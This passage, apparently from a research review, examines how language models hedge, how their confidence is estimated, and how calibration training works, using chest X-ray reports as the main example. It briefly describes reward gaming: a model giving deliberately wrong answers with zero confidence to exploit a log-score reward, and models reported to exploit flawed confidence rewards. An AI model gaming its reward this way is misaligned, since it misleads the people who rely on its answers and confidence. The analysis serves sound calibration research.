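Researchers also disagree about whether a hedge is part of the claim. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tests whether models stick to the information they have, under the rule that "a hedge does not cancel a claim". A model that writes "I don't know, but it usually depends on X" has still made a claim about X. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) uses the opposite rule, under which words like "likely" determine what the evidence has to show. That makes sense for checking whether a conclusion goes beyond its evidence, but a test for doubt has to separate the hedge from the finding, because otherwise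 the hedge can't be shown to be wrong.

An estimate of a model's confidence also depends on whether the researcher measures confidence in the hedged sentence or in the underlying diagnosis. Suppose a model writes 20 reports on the same chest X-ray. In 18 it writes that pneumonia cannot be excluded, and in two that there is no pneumonia. When the researcher asks it 20 times whether the patient has pneumonia, it answers yes four times. Its estimated confidence is 0.9 for the hedged sentence and 0.2 for pneumonia.

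If readers take the phrase to mean 30%, the hedge closely matches the model's confidence in pneumonia, with a faithfulness score of 0.9. Using the model's confidence in the hedged sentence instead would give a score of 0.4 and make a real hedge look unnecessary. The researcher should therefore measure confidence in what Eikema and colleagues call the "asserted contents", which stay the same when only the hedging changes.

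### Three ways to estimate confidence

If a researcher asks a model how sure it is, the answer is more wording of the kind being tested. There are three main alternatives to asking. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word, and a probe is a small program that uses a model's hidden states to predict whether the model's answer is right.

| Estimate | What it needs | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
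| Sampling consistency | Repeated answers and a way to spot contradictions | The model repeats the same wrong answer |
| Token probability | Access to the probabilities of the model's words | The score depends on the phrasing and the prompt |
| Probe | Access to hidden states and examples with known answers | The probe stops working on new kinds of text |

Sampling works with any chatbot, but it takes more computation because the model has to answer many times. It also treats agreement among the answers as confidence, even when the model is wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra answers to a question. A sampling measure based on how widely the answers' meanings vary had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 for telling right answers from wrong ones when the errors varied. Its AUC fell to 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated errors,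 which is about the same as guessing or worse.

That failure was almost guaranteed, because the researchers had selected errors on which the answers agreed. The probe results are more informative. Probes trained and tested on the same set of questions still had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86 on the repeated errors, so the hidden states held some information that the repeated answers didn't reveal.

A model that repeats the same error across samples may sincerely hold the wrong answer, in which case firm wording reflects its confidence accurately. But if the probe has detected real doubt, a hedge could be honest even though sampling would make it look unnecessary. The probe might instead have learned which questions tend to be hard, so its success doesn't prove that the model was in doubt.

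Reasoning can make agreement among a model's answers a weaker sign that they are correct. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of Qwen3 on five sets of questions, with the reasoning mode on and off. With reasoning, the model was right more often, but its wrong answers were more likely to match. The chance that two wrong answers matched rose in all ten comparisons, including from 38% to 51% for the smaller model on one set of maths problems. Althoubi also cites a 2026 study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on hard science questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed.

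Measuring token probability takes less computation, because the model has to answer only once. But the probability of "Pneumonia cannot be excluded" is the chance that the model mentions pneumonia multiplied by the chance that it then uses this phrase. If both are 0.9, the sentence has a probability of 0.81, even if the model, when asked whether the patient has pneumonia, would answer yes only 20% of the time. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) summarises earlier research in which models' probabilities looked well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but not in free text.

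The prompt also affects the test's result. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer fixed and changed the text before it, using five open models and four sets of questions. The average score based on the answer's token probabilities was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The score's AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.76, while the AUC of the models' stated confidence stayed at 0.70. Either measure could therefore look better, depending on the prompt.

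This is a serious problem for anyone comparing a formal report with a plain answer, because a new prompt could change the probability even if the model's interpretation of the film stays the same. Asking the same yes-or-no question each time, as Elyassirad and colleagues did with MedGemma, makes the scores easier to compare.

Probes can find information that a model's words don't convey. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites probes with AUCs of about 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was almost useless. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models form an internal assessment while answering, which helps explain variation in their stated confidence that token probabilities don't.

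But a probe may work only on text like its training examples. For *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes and scored how well they picked out unreliable answers, from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect. One of the best designs scored 0.63 on short answers from Llama 3.1 8B when its training and test questions came from the same source. Training it on a single dataset from a different task lowered the score to 0.32. On longer texts, the same change lowered it from 0.32 to 0.04.

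Token probability did no better on those longer texts, scoring −0.01. However, *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) reports that some probes trained on short answers perform reasonably well on longer factual texts about a named subject. Stacey and colleagues also got better results when a language model judged which answers were correct, so the way researchers define an error may explain part of the disagreement. Using a probe trained on trivia to judge radiology reports would still be risky.

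No method wins everywhere. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, tested a small Llama model on four sets of questions. On trivia, the AUC was 0.84 for token probability, 0.79 for sampling and 0.70 for stated confidence. They also tried a method that combines the first two:

uncertainty = −log(probability of the answer) × average difference from the other answers

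The hybrid had the best AUC, or tied for it, on three of the four sets. But because it multiplies two uncertainties, and the second is zero when all the answers agree, the result is then zero however improbable the answer was. The hybrid therefore misses the same repeated errors as sampling. For high-risk uses, the paper suggests a more cautious rule that takes the larger of the two uncertainties.

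Bani-Harouni and colleagues compared the methods on chest X-ray reports written by MedGemma, using each report's GREEN score as the measure of quality.

| Estimate | Calibration error (ECE) | Correlation with report quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token probability | 0.531 | 0.340 |
| Sampling consistency | 0.436 | 0.333 |
| Probe | 0.121 | 0.372 |

The probe looks far better on calibration, but it had learned the right scale by training on 3,000 reports to predict this score. The correlations, which don't depend on the scale, are all weak and close together. A researcher testing hedges in radiology should probably use more than one estimate and check whether the conclusion changes.

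### Change the genre and keep the evidence

Suppose a researcher has 200 X-rays on which a model's repeated answers about pneumonia agree 90% of the time. The researcher asks for a formal report on each X-ray, then for a plain answer to the question "Does this patient have pneumonia?" The model hedges in 60% of the reports and 15% of the plain answers, but its repeated answers agree 90% of the time in both styles.

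The film and the confidence are the same, so the 45-point gap must come from the request. At least three-quarters of the hedges in the reports are there because the model was writing a report.

The hedges in the plain answers may still be dishonest, and the plain style may have too many or too few of them. At a confidence of 0.9, a mild hedge such as "very likely" would be reasonable on every film. The gap also doesn't prove that the model inherited the extra hedges from radiologists, because a safety instruction that applies only to medical reports could have the same effect. Inheritance would be a more convincing explanation if the model used radiologists' own phrases about as often as they do on similar films.

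A simpler version of this test varies the tone of the prompt. *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), by a high-school student, tested GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 50 factual questions and 50 questions of opinion, such as whether remote work is better than office work. Each question had one version that invited caveats, one that was neutral, and one that ended, "I need a straight answer. No maybes, no qualifiers, just tell me." A language model then rated the hedging in the 900 answers from 0 to 4.

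| Questions | Invites caveats | Neutral | Demands a straight answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opinion | 2.38 | 1.59 | 0.43 |
| Factual | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

These are large changes, and the models are unlikely to have become much surer about remote work because someone sounded impatient. But "no qualifiers" is an instruction not to hedge, so the experiment partly measured how well the models followed instructions. In one answer, Claude said that eating meat is unethical, then added that it had left out the qualifiers because the user had asked it to, and that leaving them out was misleading. The experiment also didn't measure accuracy or confidence, and each model answered each version only once.

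Other prompts mix tone and instructions in the same way. One that Liu and colleagues wrote for *MetaFaith* gives the model "a shy and bashful personality" and also tells it to use hedging language. A cleaner test would change the user's mood and never mention caution. *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, a 2025 study by Jackson and colleagues, came closer to this and found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when users sounded anxious. But the study was about explanations, and anxious users might get fewer of those without any change in how much the model hedges.

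### Change the evidence and keep the genre

The genre test can't show whether the model hedges less in reports when its uncertainty falls. To test this, the researcher chooses films on which the same invented model's consistency is only 0.6. The model again hedges in 60% of its reports. The researcher then adds CT results that settle whether each patient has pneumonia. Consistency rises to 0.98, but the model still hedges in 52% of its reports.

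Almost all the measured doubt has gone but most of the hedges remain, so doubt about pneumonia can't explain most of the hedging in the new reports. The fall from 60% to 52% may mean that a few of the hedges did reflect doubt, but the strength of that evidence depends on the number of films. If the two rates came from separate sets of 100 films, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points, so a fall of 8 could easily be chance. With 1,000 films in each set, it would be about 2 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

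Some of the remaining hedges could still be appropriate. If the model's task is to describe the X-ray, "pneumonia cannot be excluded on this film" is as reasonable after the CT scan as before it, so the researcher should ask for a conclusion about the patient that uses all the evidence. A hedge about the cause of the pneumonia shouldn't count against the model, because the scan may not have settled that. Adding an irrelevant scan, such as one of an ankle, to some cases would also help show whether extra text alone changes how the model writes.

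One can also run the test in reverse by making the evidence worse, for example by blurring the film or deleting the reason for the exam. AuntMinnie reported that radiologists hedge more when that reason is missing.

Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*, added noise, blur or compression to ordinary photographs, then asked three older models to answer questions about them and state their confidence. On easy questions, accuracy fell slightly as the images got worse, while confidence stayed fairly stable. On harder questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew more clearly. When a photo of a sheep was nearly clear, GPT-4V mentioned the tag on its ear and gave 95% confidence. With more noise, it answered that there was nothing unusual about the sheep and again gave 95%. The models sometimes refused to answer questions about very distorted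 images, which can be an honest sign of doubt that a count of hedges would miss.

In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) compared stated confidence with token probability on the same answers. Two small models chose from four options to identify the food in 100 photographs that had been darkened, blurred or otherwise degraded. One of them, Qwen2-VL-2B, stated an average confidence of 0.87 to 0.90 in every condition. On strongly blurred photos, its token probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.57 for stated confidence. The 0.96 is an imprecise estimate because the model made only about seven mistakes on those photos.

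In the darkest photos, the model's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly worse than guessing. Its stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and its token probability by 0.06. Judging by its token probability, the model was still almost as confident, even though it was usually wrong. A researcher who assumed that darkness had made it unsure would wrongly conclude that its steady wording hid doubt. Making the evidence worse tests faithfulness only if the model's measured confidence changes. If only its accuracy changes, the result is about calibration.

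### Compare errors on equally hard cases

The last test is whether hedged claims are wrong more often than firm ones. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) sorted two models' "as far as I know" claims by their wording and counted how many were right.

| Wording | Qwen | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 79.9% | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 41.7% | 51.2% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 28.3% | 30.0% |
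| No such wording | 58.7% | 61.1% |

The order is what a reader would hope for, although Qwen used none of these phrases in 67% of its answers. But the comparison didn't match the questions for difficulty. A model that had learned to write "possibly" about obscure people would show the same pattern even if the word were unrelated to its confidence in a particular answer, because it would also make more mistakes about those people.

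The invented films used earlier to explain copied hedges show how this can mislead. The model was wrong more often on films where it hedged, but only because it hedged more on hazy films, where it made more errors. On the 200 hazy films, it was wrong 40% of the time whether or not it hedged. A reader could infer from a hedge that a film was probably hazy, but not which hazy films the model had misread.

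Now suppose a second model hedges on 132 of those hazy films and is wrong about 66 of them (50%). It is firm on the other 68 and wrong about 14 of them (21%). Its overall error rate on hazy films is still 40%, but it is now more likely to be wrong when it hedges than when it is firm. A doctor could use that information, whatever caused the model to hedge.

To compare errors fairly, the researcher needs the model's best yes-or-no answer for each X-ray, which a sentence like "pneumonia cannot be excluded" doesn't give. The researcher also has to choose a measure of difficulty for matching cases, such as image quality, the type of finding, or how often other models get the case wrong. Matching cases on the model's own confidence would be a mistake, because it would remove the difference that a real hedge should reflect.

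A model can also fail this test when its hedges accurately reflect its confidence, as MedGemma probably would on calcification. A researcher should check whether the model's confidence predicts its errors at all before attributing the failure to the wording.

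## Can a model be trained to hedge only when it is unsure?

Researchers can train a model to state its confidence quite accurately on short factual questions, where two methods have cut calibration error from about 0.35 to about 0.03. This is harder for professional documents. The most developed attempt, in radiology, adds a fairly useful number to each report but does not change the hedges in the text.

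Any such training needs a target for the stated confidence to match. The target can be how consistently the model gives the same answer or how often its answers are right. The choice matters because a model can be consistently wrong.

### Asking for better hedges

The easiest method is to prompt the model. This gives it no target, so it has to judge its own confidence. For *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write the prompts. The most successful prompts describe the model as highly sensitive to its own certainty and give examples of hedging language. The prompt goes into the system instructions, so the method works with any chatbot that follows instructions.

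On questions about obscure people and works, GPT-4o mini's faithfulness score rose from 0.57 with a plain request to hedge to 0.75 with the *MetaFaith* prompts. Human judges also preferred the *MetaFaith* answers in 83% of comparisons. But a model could score the same 0.75 by expressing 50% confidence in every answer, so the score doesn't show that the model hedged where it was unsure. Prompts that described hedging language but left out the part about self-knowledge still scored 0.68 to 0.69, so most of the gain came from encouraging the model to hedge.

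Five of the six researchers have since turned to training. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, write that the effectiveness of the earlier prompts depends on how well a model follows instructions, and that the prompts make its answers less accurate. The original paper reported that the prompts largely preserved accuracy.

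### Training on examples with the right hedge

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems. They labeled each answer with GPT-3's success rate on that type of problem. If it solved 30% of one kind of subtraction problem, all its answers to those problems got the label "30%", or one of five words for levels of confidence. Arithmetic was a good test because the problems that were hard for GPT-3 differed from those that were hard for people, so it couldn't succeed by copying human doubts.

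The model was trained on about 10,000 examples of addition and subtraction, then tested on new kinds of problems. On questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208, its stated confidence was off by an average of 16 percentage points. A baseline that always stated the confidence level that worked best in training would have been off by 31. On multiplication and division, the model was off by 19 points and the baseline by only 8.5, although their squared errors were about equal.

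The labels were crude. Lin and colleagues admit that a correct answer to 10 × 10 could get a low label because GPT-3 did poorly on most two-digit multiplications. They also found that meaningless names for the five levels worked slightly better than words like "low" and "lowest", so what GPT-3 had already learned about those words apparently didn't help.

They also point out that a model could be well calibrated just by imitating a well-calibrated person, without sharing that person's beliefs. This applies to every inherited hedge.

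Eikema and colleagues instead based their confidence labels on how consistent the model's answers were, so they didn't need to know which answers were right. They drew ten answers to each of 5,654 questions. An answer's confidence was the share of the other nine that didn't contradict it. They converted this number to a phrase using a table based on research into how people interpret such phrases. For example, if six of the other nine didn't contradict an answer, its confidence was 0.67 and its phrase was "likely". A second model worked the phrase into the answer, and they then trained the original model on the results.

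With a normal prompt, training raised the faithfulness score of OLMo2 13B, the largest model tested, from 0.52 to 0.78. Asking the untrained model to hedge had raised it to only 0.58. Although 0.78 is barely above the coin-toss score, the improvement seems real because the trained model used the whole range of phrases. Scattering the same mix of phrases across its answers at random would give a score of only about 0.63. The training carried over to two other sets of trivia questions, with scores of 0.76 and 0.77, and accuracy fell by at most 3.3 points.

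The trained model's sentences can be very odd. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, it replied, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." More than half of its answers to the obscure questions used "impossible" or "almost impossible". A person who was unsure would say "I don't know, but my best guess is Bryan Elsley." Calling a guess impossible tells the reader that it is false, which is a much stronger claim than saying it has little support. The score doesn't penalise this, because the judge used the same phrase table as the training.

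### Rewarding what a reader learns

Using a phrase table means assuming that readers agree on what the phrases mean. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) avoided that assumption in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* by rewarding a model for its effect on a reader. Their model, Llama 2 7B, wrote a paragraph about a topic. A reader then used the paragraph to estimate the probabilities of possible answers to a related question, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the right answer. The reward was −0.51 if that probability was 60%, and −3.00 if it was 5%.

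Smaller models stood in for human readers during training because people would have been far too slow. The trained model learned to state its confidence in its claims. For example, it wrote "with 75% confidence" that a racing-car designer had worked for Ferrari. Human readers made better-calibrated and at least equally accurate forecasts when they read its paragraphs than when they read those of a model trained only to be correct. With simulated readers, the benefit extended to science exams, biomedical questions and biographies, none of which were in the training data.

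This kind of reward would suit professional prose. If a model writes "pneumonia cannot be excluded" in every report, the phrase gives readers no reason to change their forecast from one patient to the next. The model could get a higher reward by varying the phrase with the evidence. The hard part would be finding a stand-in reader who interprets radiology phrases as a referring doctor does.

### Why a scoring rule rewards honesty

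The logarithmic reward works because it is a proper scoring rule, one that pays best on average when the stated probability is the true one. Researchers can also apply it directly to a model's stated confidence, p:

reward = log p if the answer is right, log(1 − p) if it is wrong

If the true chance of being right is q, the average reward is:

average reward = q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The slope of this expression with respect to p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p). It is positive when p is below q, zero when they are equal, and negative when p is above q, so the average reward peaks at p = q.

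Some rewards that look sensible lack this property. The table compares the log score with a simpler reward, 1 minus the distance between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The true chance of being right is 0.7 throughout.

| Stated confidence | Average log score | Average simple reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | −0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | −0.611 | 0.58 |
| 0.95 | −0.935 | 0.68 |

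Under the log score, honesty pays best, and claiming 95% is worse than shrugging and saying 50%. Under the simple reward, the exaggeration wins.

The log score has the same form as the penalty used to train a model to copy radiologists' hedges. But under the log score, a model does best when its confidence matches how often it is right, rather than how often experts hedge.

In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) used this reward to train Llama 3 8B on trivia. The model answered each question and then stated its confidence from 0 to 10, and they trained only the stated confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.346 to 0.023, while accuracy stayed at 63%. The AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.59 to 0.86.

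The benefits of training on trivia carried over only partly to other subjects. When the same model answered medical exam questions without further training, its ECE was 0.11, down from 0.45 before the trivia training, but its AUC was only 0.66. On common-sense questions, its AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.64, but its ECE didn't improve (0.28 before and 0.29 after).

### When the answers are in training too

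*Rewarding Doubt* trained only the model's confidence. If training can also change the answers, the log score rewards a model for giving a ridiculous answer and saying that it has no chance of being right, because that confidence is perfectly calibrated.

Suppose the model earns an extra point for each right answer, and its best answer has a 50% chance of being right. If it gives that answer and reports 50% confidence, it averages 0.5 for correctness and −0.693 for confidence, or −0.193 in total. It would score higher, at 0, by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

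Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, solved this by using squared error, which can't grow without limit:

reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − (stated confidence − outcome)²

In the same example, the honest answer averages 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, and the deliberately wrong one still scores 0. If the model reports its confidence honestly, an answer with probability q of being right earns an average reward of q², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

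They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that came with a set of paragraphs, after removing some or all of the relevant paragraphs from many of the examples. Ordinary training, which rewarded only right answers, gave an accuracy of 63.0% and an ECE of 0.37. With the new reward, accuracy was 62.1% and the ECE was 0.03. On six other sets of questions, ordinary training made the model's confidence less reliable, raising the average ECE from 0.40 to 0.46, while training with the new reward lowered it to 0.21.

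*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) also derives a practical interpretation of this reward. A doctor might act on an answer only when the model's confidence is at least t, gaining 1 − t if the answer is right and losing t if it is wrong. Averaging the doctor's result over every threshold from 0 to 1 and doubling it gives exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues used, so training with that reward serves both cautious and bold doctors.

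*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that even when the reward supplies the right incentive, limited data, imperfect training or a change in the questions can leave a model poorly calibrated. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models also exploit flaws in confidence rewards on practical datasets. Researchers are still adjusting the method. *RL-ARC* (2026), for instance, uses the confidence a model expresses in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

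### Scoring every sentence

A legal memo or a radiology report makes many claims, so one confidence score for the whole text is of limited use. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to put a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence, using a log-based reward and checking the sentences against web pages. On biographies, which weren't part of the training, Llama 3 8B's expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) fell from 0.24 before training to 0.11 after. The correlation between its scores and the truth of its sentences rose from 0.01 to 0.69.

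They also showed why a reward can work better than labelled examples. After one true sentence about King's College, Cambridge, the model trained with rewards ranked a score of 10 first, followed by 9, 8 and 7. A model trained on labelled examples also ranked 10 first, but it ranked 0 second. It had learned the scores only as different words, not that 9 is close to 10. Examples that pair sentences with hedges could have the same weakness, since they don't show that "probably" is closer to "likely" than to "impossible".

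Zhang and colleagues chose numbers over phrases because software can read and sort them more easily. They leave law and healthcare to future work.

### A confidence score for radiology reports

The *Rewarding Doubt* team took the method into radiology. Their system, ConRad, trains MedGemma to write the findings section of a chest X-ray report and then state its confidence from 0 to 10. For a whole report, Bani-Harouni and colleagues used this reward:

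reward = 100 × [s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)]

Here p is the stated confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and s is the report's GREEN score against a radiologist's report on the same film. Because s can be any value from 0 to 1, the best p is the expected GREEN score. A confidence of 3 out of 10 therefore predicts a GREEN score of about 0.3, not a 30% chance that the report is right. In a second version, the model gives a confidence for each sentence, and s is 1 if the radiologist's report supports the sentence and 0 if it doesn't.

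During training, the model wrote several reports with scores for the same film, and the researchers' program made the choices that received higher rewards than the others more likely. The researchers applied the training signal only to the words that stated confidence, so that the model couldn't raise its reward by writing a different report. Training took 3,000 reports for the first version and 1,500 for the second.

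| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole report: ECE | 0.642 | 0.106 |
| Whole report: correlation with GREEN score | 0.136 | 0.431 |
| Single sentences: ECE | 0.438 | 0.239 |
| Single sentences: AUC | 0.558 | 0.633 |
| Second dataset (IU-Xray): ECE | 0.310 | 0.034 |

The quality of the reports barely changed during training, with an average GREEN score of 0.257 before and 0.252 after. But MedGemma scored 0.283 when it didn't have to state its confidence, so just asking for a confidence number made the reports slightly worse.

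The score for a whole report could help a hospital decide which reports to check first. The scores for individual sentences are much less reliable. Radiologists' reports supported 42% of all the sentences, 56% of those with a confidence of at least 8, and 64% of the 53 sentences with a perfect 10. Sentences with higher scores were supported more often, but a doctor would expect far more than 64% from a perfect score. Deleting the low-confidence sentences would remove many correct ones, and Bani-Harouni and colleagues recommend flagging low-confidence sentences for review instead.

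They also had three raters judge every sentence in 50 reports on a five-point scale. The correlation between the model's confidence and the average rating was 0.27, up from 0.07 before training. With only 50 reports, 0.27 could just about be chance. When the researchers counted a report as acceptable only if most raters accepted every sentence, the correlation was 0.10, which could easily be chance. Few reports seem to have met that standard. The untrained model's ECE on this test was 0.842, so if the model was overconfident throughout, at most about one report in six was acceptable.

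The raters matter because the other results only measure agreement with a radiologist's report, which, as noted earlier, is partly agreement about style.

ConRad also doesn't change the hedges in the report itself. Suppose MedGemma writes "Pneumonia cannot be excluded" and adds a confidence of 9 out of 10. If radiologists usually write the same about similar films, the 9 may be accurate, since it measures the chance that the sentence agrees with their reports. But a reader could easily read the two together as a 90% chance of pneumonia.

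### From a calibrated number to a calibrated word

A developer could choose the hedge based on the model's numerical confidence estimate. Learning to express uncertainty directly in words may not be much harder for a model than learning to give a number. Eikema and colleagues' model had a faithfulness score of 0.81 when trained to predict its consistency as a number, compared with 0.78 for the version that used phrases. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reports that a small model fine-tuned to hedge gave better confidence estimates on one set of trivia questions than models that stated numbers.

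The 2026 paper by Liu and colleagues covers both how a model produces a numerical confidence score and how it expresses that score in words. In the first stage, reinforcement learning teaches the model to give each sentence a score that matches its sampling consistency. The reward also includes accuracy and factual calibration, so the model can't improve one by sacrificing the others.

The unusual part is that the model also predicts how faithful its own scores are. Among answers with above-average faithfulness, those with better predictions count for more:

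weight = 1 + [1 − (predicted faithfulness − actual faithfulness)²]

Suppose two answers are equally good, with faithful scores on 80% of their sentences. If the model predicted 90% for one and 20% for the other, their weights are 1.99 and 1.64, so training strengthens the first answer more. According to the paper, this improved the results by up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning.

In the second stage, another language model rewrites the answer, using hedges that fit each score and suit the audience. Keeping the stages separate allows the style to change without new training. It also avoids the repetitive hedging that would likely result from rewarding hedges directly, since reinforcement learning tends to settle on a few phrases and the usual faithfulness scores don't penalise a model for writing "probably" in every other line. Human judges preferred the rewritten answers to those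 of the strongest competing method 96% of the time, on qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness. This shows that the hedges read well, but not that readers inferred the right probabilities from them.

For a radiology report, the rewriting model would also have to remove the existing hedges, or "pneumonia cannot be excluded" might remain beside a new "probably". Each finding would need its own score. "There is an effusion, possibly with pneumonia" makes two claims, and a single score of 0.6 for the whole sentence wouldn't show which one is in doubt. With separate scores of 0.98 and 0.30, the model could write, "There is an effusion. Pneumonia is possible but less likely than not."

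Choosing the right phrase is a separate problem, because radiologists disagree widely about what "possibly" means. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* suggests representing each hedge as a range of probabilities instead of an average, much as Wang and colleagues did with radiologists' phrases. That would help a model avoid phrases that readers interpret very differently. A number may be the only clear way to express some levels of confidence.

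### Should the hedge match the truth or the model's belief?

The model in the earlier example finds pneumonia in every sample but is wrong on four films in ten. The method of Eikema and colleagues would teach it to write "certain", because its answers never vary. A scoring rule would teach it to state 60% confidence. If a researcher combined the two targets with equal squared penalties, the model would learn to state 80%, which matches neither its consistency nor its accuracy.

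Eikema and colleagues defend the first approach by arguing that earlier training should determine what the model believes, while their training should teach it to report those beliefs honestly. They argue that training on right and wrong answers adds new knowledge about the task and may discard the original beliefs. They accept that, under their approach, the model can be confidently wrong.

However, probes can detect signs of likely error that repeated answers miss. If a scoring rule teaches the model to use those signs, its 60% may be a better report of its inner state than "certain" would be. But if the model has only learned that 60% of pneumonia diagnoses are right, as GPT-3 learned success rates for types of arithmetic, the number reflects little about the particular film. The tests described earlier, especially comparing errors on equally hard cases, could help distinguish these two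 possibilities.

*MetaFaith* provides the strongest evidence that factual calibration and faithfulness conflict, but that evidence is weaker than it looks. Liu and colleagues found that two methods meant to improve factual calibration lowered GPT-4o mini's faithfulness score on obscure questions from 0.57 to 0.13 and 0.21. One of them, SAR, estimates confidence from word probabilities, so the drop may come from a change in the measured confidence rather than in the wording. The 0.13 is also hard to interpret because wording unrelated to the model's confidence should score at least 0.5 if the answers cover the full range of confidence. A third method, temperature scaling, improved faithfulness in about half of the tests. The later work by Liu and colleagues reports better faithfulness with no loss of factual calibration, so improving one doesn't have to worsen the other.

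For a doctor deciding about antibiotics, the 60% is more useful than "certain". Measuring consistency still helps, because it can reveal uncertainty that the stated number doesn't reflect. When Zhang and colleagues combined their model's stated confidence with a sampling-based score, the correlation with factual accuracy rose by about five points on average.

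## Should a model keep a profession's customary hedges?

A model should probably keep a customary hedge only if someone has checked that the phrase predicts the same thing in the model's reports as in professionals' reports. Designers have three main options. They can keep the customary phrases, because trained readers know the convention and a new style could mislead them. They can drop any hedge that doesn't reflect the model's uncertainty, because readers take a hedge to mean the writer is unsure. Or they can keep the professional wording and state the model's confidence separately.

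### One sentence in three versions

Suppose a chest X-ray shows a hazy patch at the base of the right lung, and radiologists usually write "pneumonia cannot be excluded" about such films. When a researcher asks a model 20 times whether the patient has pneumonia, it answers yes once, so its intrinsic confidence in pneumonia is 0.05. The hospital has also compared the model's past answers with CT scans and found that 12% of patients whose films got a similar run of answers had pneumonia.

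Suppose too that readers take "cannot be excluded" to mean a 30% chance and "no pneumonia" to mean a 5% chance.

| Option | Sentence | Chance readers infer | Faithfulness to the model | Distance from the CT rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the phrase | "Hazy patch at the right base; pneumonia cannot be excluded." | 30% | 0.75 | 18 points |
| Drop the hedge | "Hazy patch at the right base; no pneumonia." | 5% | 1.00 | 7 points |
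| Add the confidence | "Hazy patch at the right base; pneumonia cannot be excluded. Estimated chance of pneumonia: 12%." | 12% | 0.93 | 0 points |

The customary sentence makes pneumonia sound more than twice as likely as it is. The firm sentence matches the model's confidence perfectly, but 12 of every 100 patients whose reports include it have pneumonia. This can happen because a model can repeat the same mistake in nearly every answer. A missed pneumonia is usually worse than an unnecessary scan, so the sentence with the smaller error isn't clearly the better choice.

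The last version does best if the doctor relies on the number. A doctor who averages the number with the probability the phrase suggests would infer 21%, which is 9 points too high and a slightly larger error than "no pneumonia" would cause. The hospital should print 12% rather than the model's own 5%, because the doctor needs to know how often such patients have pneumonia.

### The case for keeping the phrases

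Experienced readers interpret professional phrases by custom rather than literally. Radiologists favour "consistent with" when they have no doubt, so a model that used the phrase only when a diagnosis was as likely as not would mislead every doctor who knows the custom. A doctor who has read thousands of reports from one hospital may also have learned roughly how often a diagnosis given with a particular phrase proves correct there, whereas a model with its own style has no such track record.

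A copied hedge can even keep its predictive value when it has nothing to do with the model's confidence. Let x be what the film shows and r(x) the share of radiologists who hedge about a film like that. If their hedges depend only on the film, then:

p(pneumonia | hedge) = Σ p(pneumonia | x) · r(x) · p(x) ÷ Σ r(x) · p(x)

This formula doesn't depend on who wrote the report, so if a model hedges at the same rate as radiologists on every kind of film, its hedges will predict pneumonia exactly as well as theirs do.

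In the invented example used earlier, radiologists hedge on 66% of 200 hazy films and 36% of 800 clear ones. If 30% of the patients with hazy films and 5% of the others have pneumonia, then 13% of the patients with hedged reports have it, compared with 8% of those with unhedged reports. A model that copied the radiologists' hedging perfectly would produce the same two figures, so a doctor used to the radiologists' reports could read the model's in the same way.

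But the phrase is informative only if the model can tell hazy films from clear ones, as the radiologists can. Without that ability, a model could still learn to hedge on 42% of its reports, the radiologists' overall rate. Pneumonia would then be equally common in its hedged and unhedged reports, at 10%, so the phrase would predict nothing. This would be hard to notice from the wording, because the reports would sound right and the total number of hedges would be the same.

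Two other things can break the link between a model's hedges and real uncertainty. A radiologist may hedge because of something not on the film, such as a fever recorded in the patient's notes, and a model without those notes can't hedge for the same reason. Later training can also change how often a model hedges, as it did with UR2-MLLM's use of "appears".

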